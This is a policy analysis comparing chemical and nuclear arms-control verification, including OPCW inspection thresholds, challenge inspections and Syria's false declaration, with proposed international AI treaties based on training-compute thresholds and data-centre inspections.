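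The comparison is weakened further because trained models can be copied. A country that wants ten bombs needs ten times as much uranium as it needs for one, so inspectors have a chance to notice each additional amount. A developer has to train a model only once and can then copy it. Accounting methods like those used for nuclear material are therefore useful until training ends, but they can't keep track of the finished model.

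The most serious difference from nuclear material is that the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. Even if the IAEA's critics are right that its "significant quantities", the amounts of material it treats as enough for a bomb, are eight times too high, that error has not grown. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a FLOP ceiling that was right when it was set will be eight times too high in less than two years.

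The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme to adopt the Additional Protocol. Each country then had to accept it separately, and many still haven't. If the training compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, a requirement of 10^24 FLOP would drop to about 1.4 × 10^21 in six years, well below the level at which the draft AI treaty starts monitoring. A treaty body would therefore need the power to lower the ceiling without a new round of ratification. Baker draws a similar lesson about flexible powers from the IAEA's slow response, but he adds that the original negotiators had a reason to avoid them, because governments could have used the same flexibility to weaken the safeguards.

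## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention teach?

Some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make plastics, inks and pesticides, whereas enriched uranium has few ordinary uses outside reactors. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore had to ban one use of a large civilian industry's products without stopping the rest, and a limit on AI training would have to do much the same. The convention has 193 member states, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out its inspections.

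### Thresholds that depend on danger and quantity

The Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. UK government inspection guidance (2016) describes them as roughly ranked by commercial use and relevance to chemical warfare. Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin that have almost no other use, while companies make Schedule 3 chemicals in bulk. A fourth category covers plants that make other organic chemicals, because many of these plants could switch to making something dangerous.

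Governments must declare a site to the OPCW if it handles more than a certain amount of a chemical covered by the treaty in a year. The OPCW can send inspectors if the site exceeds a second, usually higher amount.

| Category | Example | Declare above (per year) | Routine inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | 100 g for medical or research work; any amount for work on protection against chemical weapons | All declared facilities |
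| Schedule 2A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2A, others | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2B | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, used in plastics | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

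The treaty text reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) gives the declaration thresholds for Schedule 2. *Thresholds*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the Convention, lists the inspection thresholds for everything below Schedule 1. According to the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*, a country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. It may transfer them only to other members of the Convention, which can't pass them on.

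For Schedule 2 chemicals, the threshold for routine inspections is ten times the threshold for declarations, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a guide for companies. A plant that makes 5 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2B chemical appears in the OPCW's records but doesn't receive routine inspections. If its output later rises above 10 tonnes, inspectors already know where it is. Small users file nothing, and inspectors can concentrate on the sites that could supply a weapons programme.

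The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues also has tiers, at 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, but these depend almost entirely on quantity, while the chemical thresholds also depend on the substance. The declaration threshold for BZ is 200,000 times lower than the one for most unscheduled chemicals. An AI treaty could likewise set a low threshold for training models to do AI research and a high one for training models to forecast the weather. Inspectors would then need access to code and data to establish what a run was for, whereas a chemist can identify thiodiglycol from a sample.

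The Convention also bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, whether or not the chemical is listed in its schedules. Chlorine, for example, is on none of the schedules, but in 2020 the OPCW's Executive Council told Syria to declare any chlorine it held for a prohibited purpose. An AI treaty could similarly ban any model trained to carry out a prohibited task, even if the training used only 10^21 FLOP. Proving a developer's intention would be difficult, but the ban would cover dangerous models that a FLOP ceiling misses.

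### Routine visits and trade secrets

On a routine visit, inspectors check that a site's declaration is accurate and that its activities are consistent with the treaty. The OPCW (2025) reported the following industry inspections for 2024. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Category | Inspections | Inspector days | Days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 11 | 229 | 21 |
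| Schedule 2 | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3 | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Other chemical plants | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |
| **Total** | **200** | **2,223** | **11** |

Inspectors spend the most time per visit on the most dangerous chemicals, but more than two thirds of their visits are to plants in the lowest category. According to UK government guidance, these plants are relevant because of their "versatile production capabilities". Inspectors visit them because of what the owner could make there, even if nothing made there now is suspicious. These plants are the closest match for a data centre that runs finished models for customers.

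The Convention protects trade secrets through "managed access", which it sets out in most detail for challenge inspections. The inspected country can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample tests to checking whether scheduled chemicals are present. It can also have inspectors choose a random selection of buildings to enter instead of opening all of them. If it restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that it isn't hiding a violation.

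The restricted sample test resembles a program that counts a model's parameters and releases only the total. Some of the other protections wouldn't work for AI. Logging off the computers hardly hinders inspectors at a chemical plant, but at a data centre the computers are what they have come to check.

| Chemical practice | Closest AI counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly declarations | Chip registers and declared training runs | 1,000 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days |
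| Plant visits and samples | Data-centre visits and chip logs | A chip keeps no residue of past work |
| Monitoring trade in scheduled chemicals | Tracking chips from the factory | A finished model travels as a file |
| Verified destruction of weapons | Deleting a model's weights | Inspectors can't rule out another copy |
| Converting a weapons plant to civilian use | Switching a data centre to permitted work | The owner can switch it back in minutes |

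The Convention's reporting delay would be a serious problem in an AI treaty. Declarations of past activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year, so a batch of chemicals made in early January might go undeclared for almost 15 months. In that time, 1,000 H100s could complete 15 forbidden training runs. The Convention also requires sites to declare the work they expect to do in the coming year, which is closer to the advance declaration an AI treaty would need.

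Inspections of data centres would also reveal less than inspections of chemical plants. The Convention gives Schedule 3 sites and other chemical plants five days' notice of a routine inspection. In that time, a plant that had made a nerve agent would have to clean its equipment well enough to pass a chemical test, whereas a data centre would only have to load different software. Wasil and colleagues therefore think that data-centre inspections could probably detect forbidden training only if the chips kept some kind of activity log.

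The Convention has been most successful at eliminating declared weapons and production facilities. By July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 70,494 tonnes of declared weapons in the most dangerous category. It had also certified all 97 declared production facilities, 74 as destroyed and 23 as converted. Inspectors who watch a tonne of sarin burn know that the country has a tonne less, but watching someone delete a model file gives no such assurance, because copies may remain.

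### Has anyone requested a challenge inspection?

Routine visits cover declared sites, but the Convention also lets any member request a challenge inspection of any location in another member's territory, as IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC* explains. The inspected country can't refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous, abusive or outside the treaty's scope.

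The Convention's inspection procedure is much stronger than the equivalent in the draft AI treaty, which either the United States or China could block, but it is slow by the standards of AI training. The inspected country gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team lands, and then has up to 108 hours to let inspectors inside the site. Together these can total five days, long enough for a large cluster to finish a forbidden run.

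According to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025. Inspectors have only carried out practice inspections, including a trial in the United States that the OPCW announced in August 2001.

Members have had reasons to request challenge inspections. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the Convention in the treaty's first five years but didn't request an inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the American-led coalition should have requested one after a chemical attack in Douma in April 2018, instead of bombing Syrian sites a week later.

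Governments have preferred less formal options, such as the special missions the OPCW has sent to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine, Germany and the United Kingdom, some at the host's request. These worked where the host wanted help, but a government hiding a forbidden training run wouldn't invite inspectors in.

An unused power may also be hard to use at short notice. As of May 2025, 51 members hadn't told the OPCW where an inspection team should enter their country, and 20 hadn't given adequate information about visas. The OPCW warned that such gaps could seriously delay a response. An AI treaty would need to settle visas, flights and entry points before anyone raised a suspicion.

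### Syria's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 to avoid airstrikes after a chemical attack near Damascus. It declared weapons at 26 locations (Associated Press, *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Foreign facilities destroyed all the declared chemicals that left Syria in 2014, and the OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 declared production facilities.

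But the declaration was false. Inspectors found so many gaps and contradictions that they never accepted it as accurate and complete. Of the 26 issues they had raised since 2014, 19 were still open in May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). The OPCW also had information about more than 100 other locations that might have been part of the programme.

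Inspectors made their main discovery only after the government that wrote the declaration fell in December 2024. In May 2026 they found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. Some were of the type used in the 2013 attack, according to UN News' *Syria*, which credits the new government with giving inspectors access and documents. By then the new government had handed over more than 60,000 pages. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, its first such verification in Syria since 2014, Ibrahim (2026) reports for Syria's state news agency in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

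The OPCW therefore knew for more than a decade that something was wrong but couldn't find the weapons. Inspectors of AI chips could be in the same position. If a manufacturer's records showed 1,000 H100s that appeared on no country's register, inspectors would know the chips were unaccounted for but not which building to search.

Penalties did little to change Syria's behavior. In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and resolve the open issues. Syria did neither, and in April 2021 the members suspended some of its rights. The weapons stayed hidden for another five years. An AI treaty would have to specify in advance how long a country could leave a gap in its chip accounts unexplained before the other parties treated it as a violation.

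Physical evidence also helped in Syria in a way it couldn't with AI. In August 2025 inspectors sampled decaying buried barrels, and laboratories found a chemical warfare agent. Further samples in January revealed a second one.

### National or international inspectors?

The OPCW employs its own inspectors, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union sent inspectors to each other's missile bases. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of such arrangements. In April 2026 it invited about 60 people to a two-day research sprint on what the data might mean for AI.

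*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, sorts 99 verification mechanisms in 31 agreements from 1959 to 2015 by who carries them out. The numbers of multilateral mechanisms below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Who inspects | Bilateral agreements | Multilateral agreements |
|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | 58 (95%) | 20 (53%) |
| A body that the treaty created | 3 (5%) for both kinds of body | 10 (26%) |
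| An existing outside body | included above | 8 (21%) |
| **Total** | **61** | **38** |

One reason for the difference is practical. Two countries can easily inspect each other, but if each of the Convention's 193 members inspected all the others, they would need 37,056 separate arrangements. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, another paper from the sprint, add that a country would find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as political.

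An AI treaty that began with the United States and China would therefore have good precedents for using national inspectors, as the draft by Scher and colleagues proposes. Each side would trust its own people to look hard for violations, but developers in other countries would have more reason to trust an international team.

Chennery and colleagues also found that international inspectors tend to get access to wider areas, while national ones get closer access to particular items. This suggests that American and Chinese specialists could examine the chips at each other's declared data centres, while an international body searches for undeclared data centres. For the near term, the team instead recommends that governments oversee AI laboratories under bilateral agreements while building up an international inspectorate. Its data offer little support for having governments oversee laboratories,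 because they cover governments checking other governments, not companies.

Either kind of inspectorate would struggle to recruit. Nuclear and chemical inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies earn $500,000 to $3 million, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The OPCW also limits most inspectors to seven years of service, which it says makes it hard to keep the right mix of skills. In 2024 its members agreed to let it rehire former inspectors. A national team could borrow experts from its own country's laboratories, but those experts would also be best able to use a rival's secrets.

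### Inspections that nobody has to request

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new international organisation for AI with three ways of finding violations. It would continuously monitor electricity data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and measurements volunteered by companies. It would inspect sites routinely, after an anomaly or at a member's request. Certain anomalies in computing activity would also trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so no government would have to make an accusation.

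The reason given for the automatic trigger is that governments don't request challenge inspections when the suspected violator has a powerful protector. This is plausible, but the Convention's record can't confirm it, because nobody has requested a challenge inspection of any country, with or without a protector. Governments may also want to avoid revealing their intelligence, or fear that the accused will demand an inspection in return. An automatic trigger would help with all three problems, since no government would have to make the request.

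The Convention already does something similar on a small scale. The OPCW chooses many of its routine inspections partly at random, so a visit doesn't imply suspicion. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would extend this to undeclared sites, where a mistake is more serious. If the monitoring system flagged one hidden cluster and, by mistake, 100 other buildings, the 20 challenge inspections a year that the draft AI treaty allows in one country would have only about a 20% chance of finding the cluster.

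A violator could also avoid setting off the trigger. Wasil and colleagues suggest that it could put a data centre inside a power plant to disguise its electricity use, or pump the heat into a large body of water. The proposal models its monitoring network on the nuclear test-ban treaty's, but a government can withhold or falsify electricity records, which it can't do with seismic waves. Automatic triggers would therefore work best for chips already under monitoring, though the host country would still have to let inspectors in.

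The same paper argues that AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons because sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train a medical model or one that writes cyberweapons. This is a little unfair to the OPCW. Of its 200 industry inspections in 2024, 189 were at sites outside Schedule 1, so most of its industrial work already concerns chemicals or plants with civilian uses. The paper's stronger argument is that the Convention's 1997 procedures still largely work because the weapons have hardly changed, whereas AI capabilities move on every 6 to 24 months. According to the FCDO's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, Britain wants members to update the Convention's verification system partly through a review conference in 2028. A FLOP ceiling would need updating sooner than that to keep up with AI capabilities.

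### How much can 31 agreements show?

A third team from the sprint, Wan, Miars and colleagues, tried to measure how strict each treaty's verification is. *Trust but Quantify* scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 based on six features. The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the largest weights, at 2.0 each, followed by automatic triggers and coverage of the weapon's life cycle, at 1.5 each. The independence of the inspectors and protection for satellites and other national monitoring have lower weights.

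| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal | 48.82 |
| Open Skies | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Treaties on high-risk weapons scored an average of 13.97 points higher than treaties on low-risk weapons. Wan and colleagues take this as partial evidence that governments verify more dangerous weapons more strictly. They stress that there are exceptions, such as the Biological Weapons Convention, which covers very dangerous weapons but has no verification protocol.

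The weights are a matter of judgement, and they affect the result. Suppose one treaty scores 0.8 out of 1 for its number of mechanisms and 0.2 for independent inspectors, while another has the reverse. With equal weights they tie. If the number of mechanisms counts twice as much, the first scores 1.8 and the second 1.2. The scoring therefore favours treaties in which the parties inspect each other, which weakens the team's finding that multilateral agreements have weaker verification. The team published a tool that lets readers change the weights.

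Counting mechanisms also favors longer treaties. A treaty with five overlapping inspection rights could score higher than one with a single right that works. The score is based on the treaty's text, so a provision for challenge inspections can raise it even if nobody has ever requested one.

Wan and colleagues attribute the highest scores to political symmetry, meaning that both sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks. That explanation fits the three American–Soviet or American–Russian treaties but not the Iran deal, which was multilateral, put inspectors in only one country and still came fourth. Pressure on a weaker state may therefore be another way to get strict verification.

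The 13.97-point gap is also uncertain. If the scores within each group had a standard deviation of 15 points and the groups were about equal in size, the margin of error would be roughly 11 points either way. Even this estimate wrongly treats the treaties as independent. START built on the inspections in the INF Treaty, and New START built on START, so many of the 58 bilateral mechanisms that the parties ran themselves reflect the habits of the same two governments.

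The same caution applies to Chennery and colleagues' finding that international bodies carry out 9 of the 13 mechanisms for challenging a suspected violation. This supports the case for international inspectors, but with only 13 cases, the underlying share could be anywhere from about 39% to 91%, even if every case were independent. The teams also disagree slightly about the number of treaties in their source, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues give as 33.

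The database shows that pairs of governments have nearly always inspected each other directly, while larger groups have often used an institution. It can't show which arrangement catches more cheating, because it records the inspections that treaties allowed, not the violations that inspectors missed.
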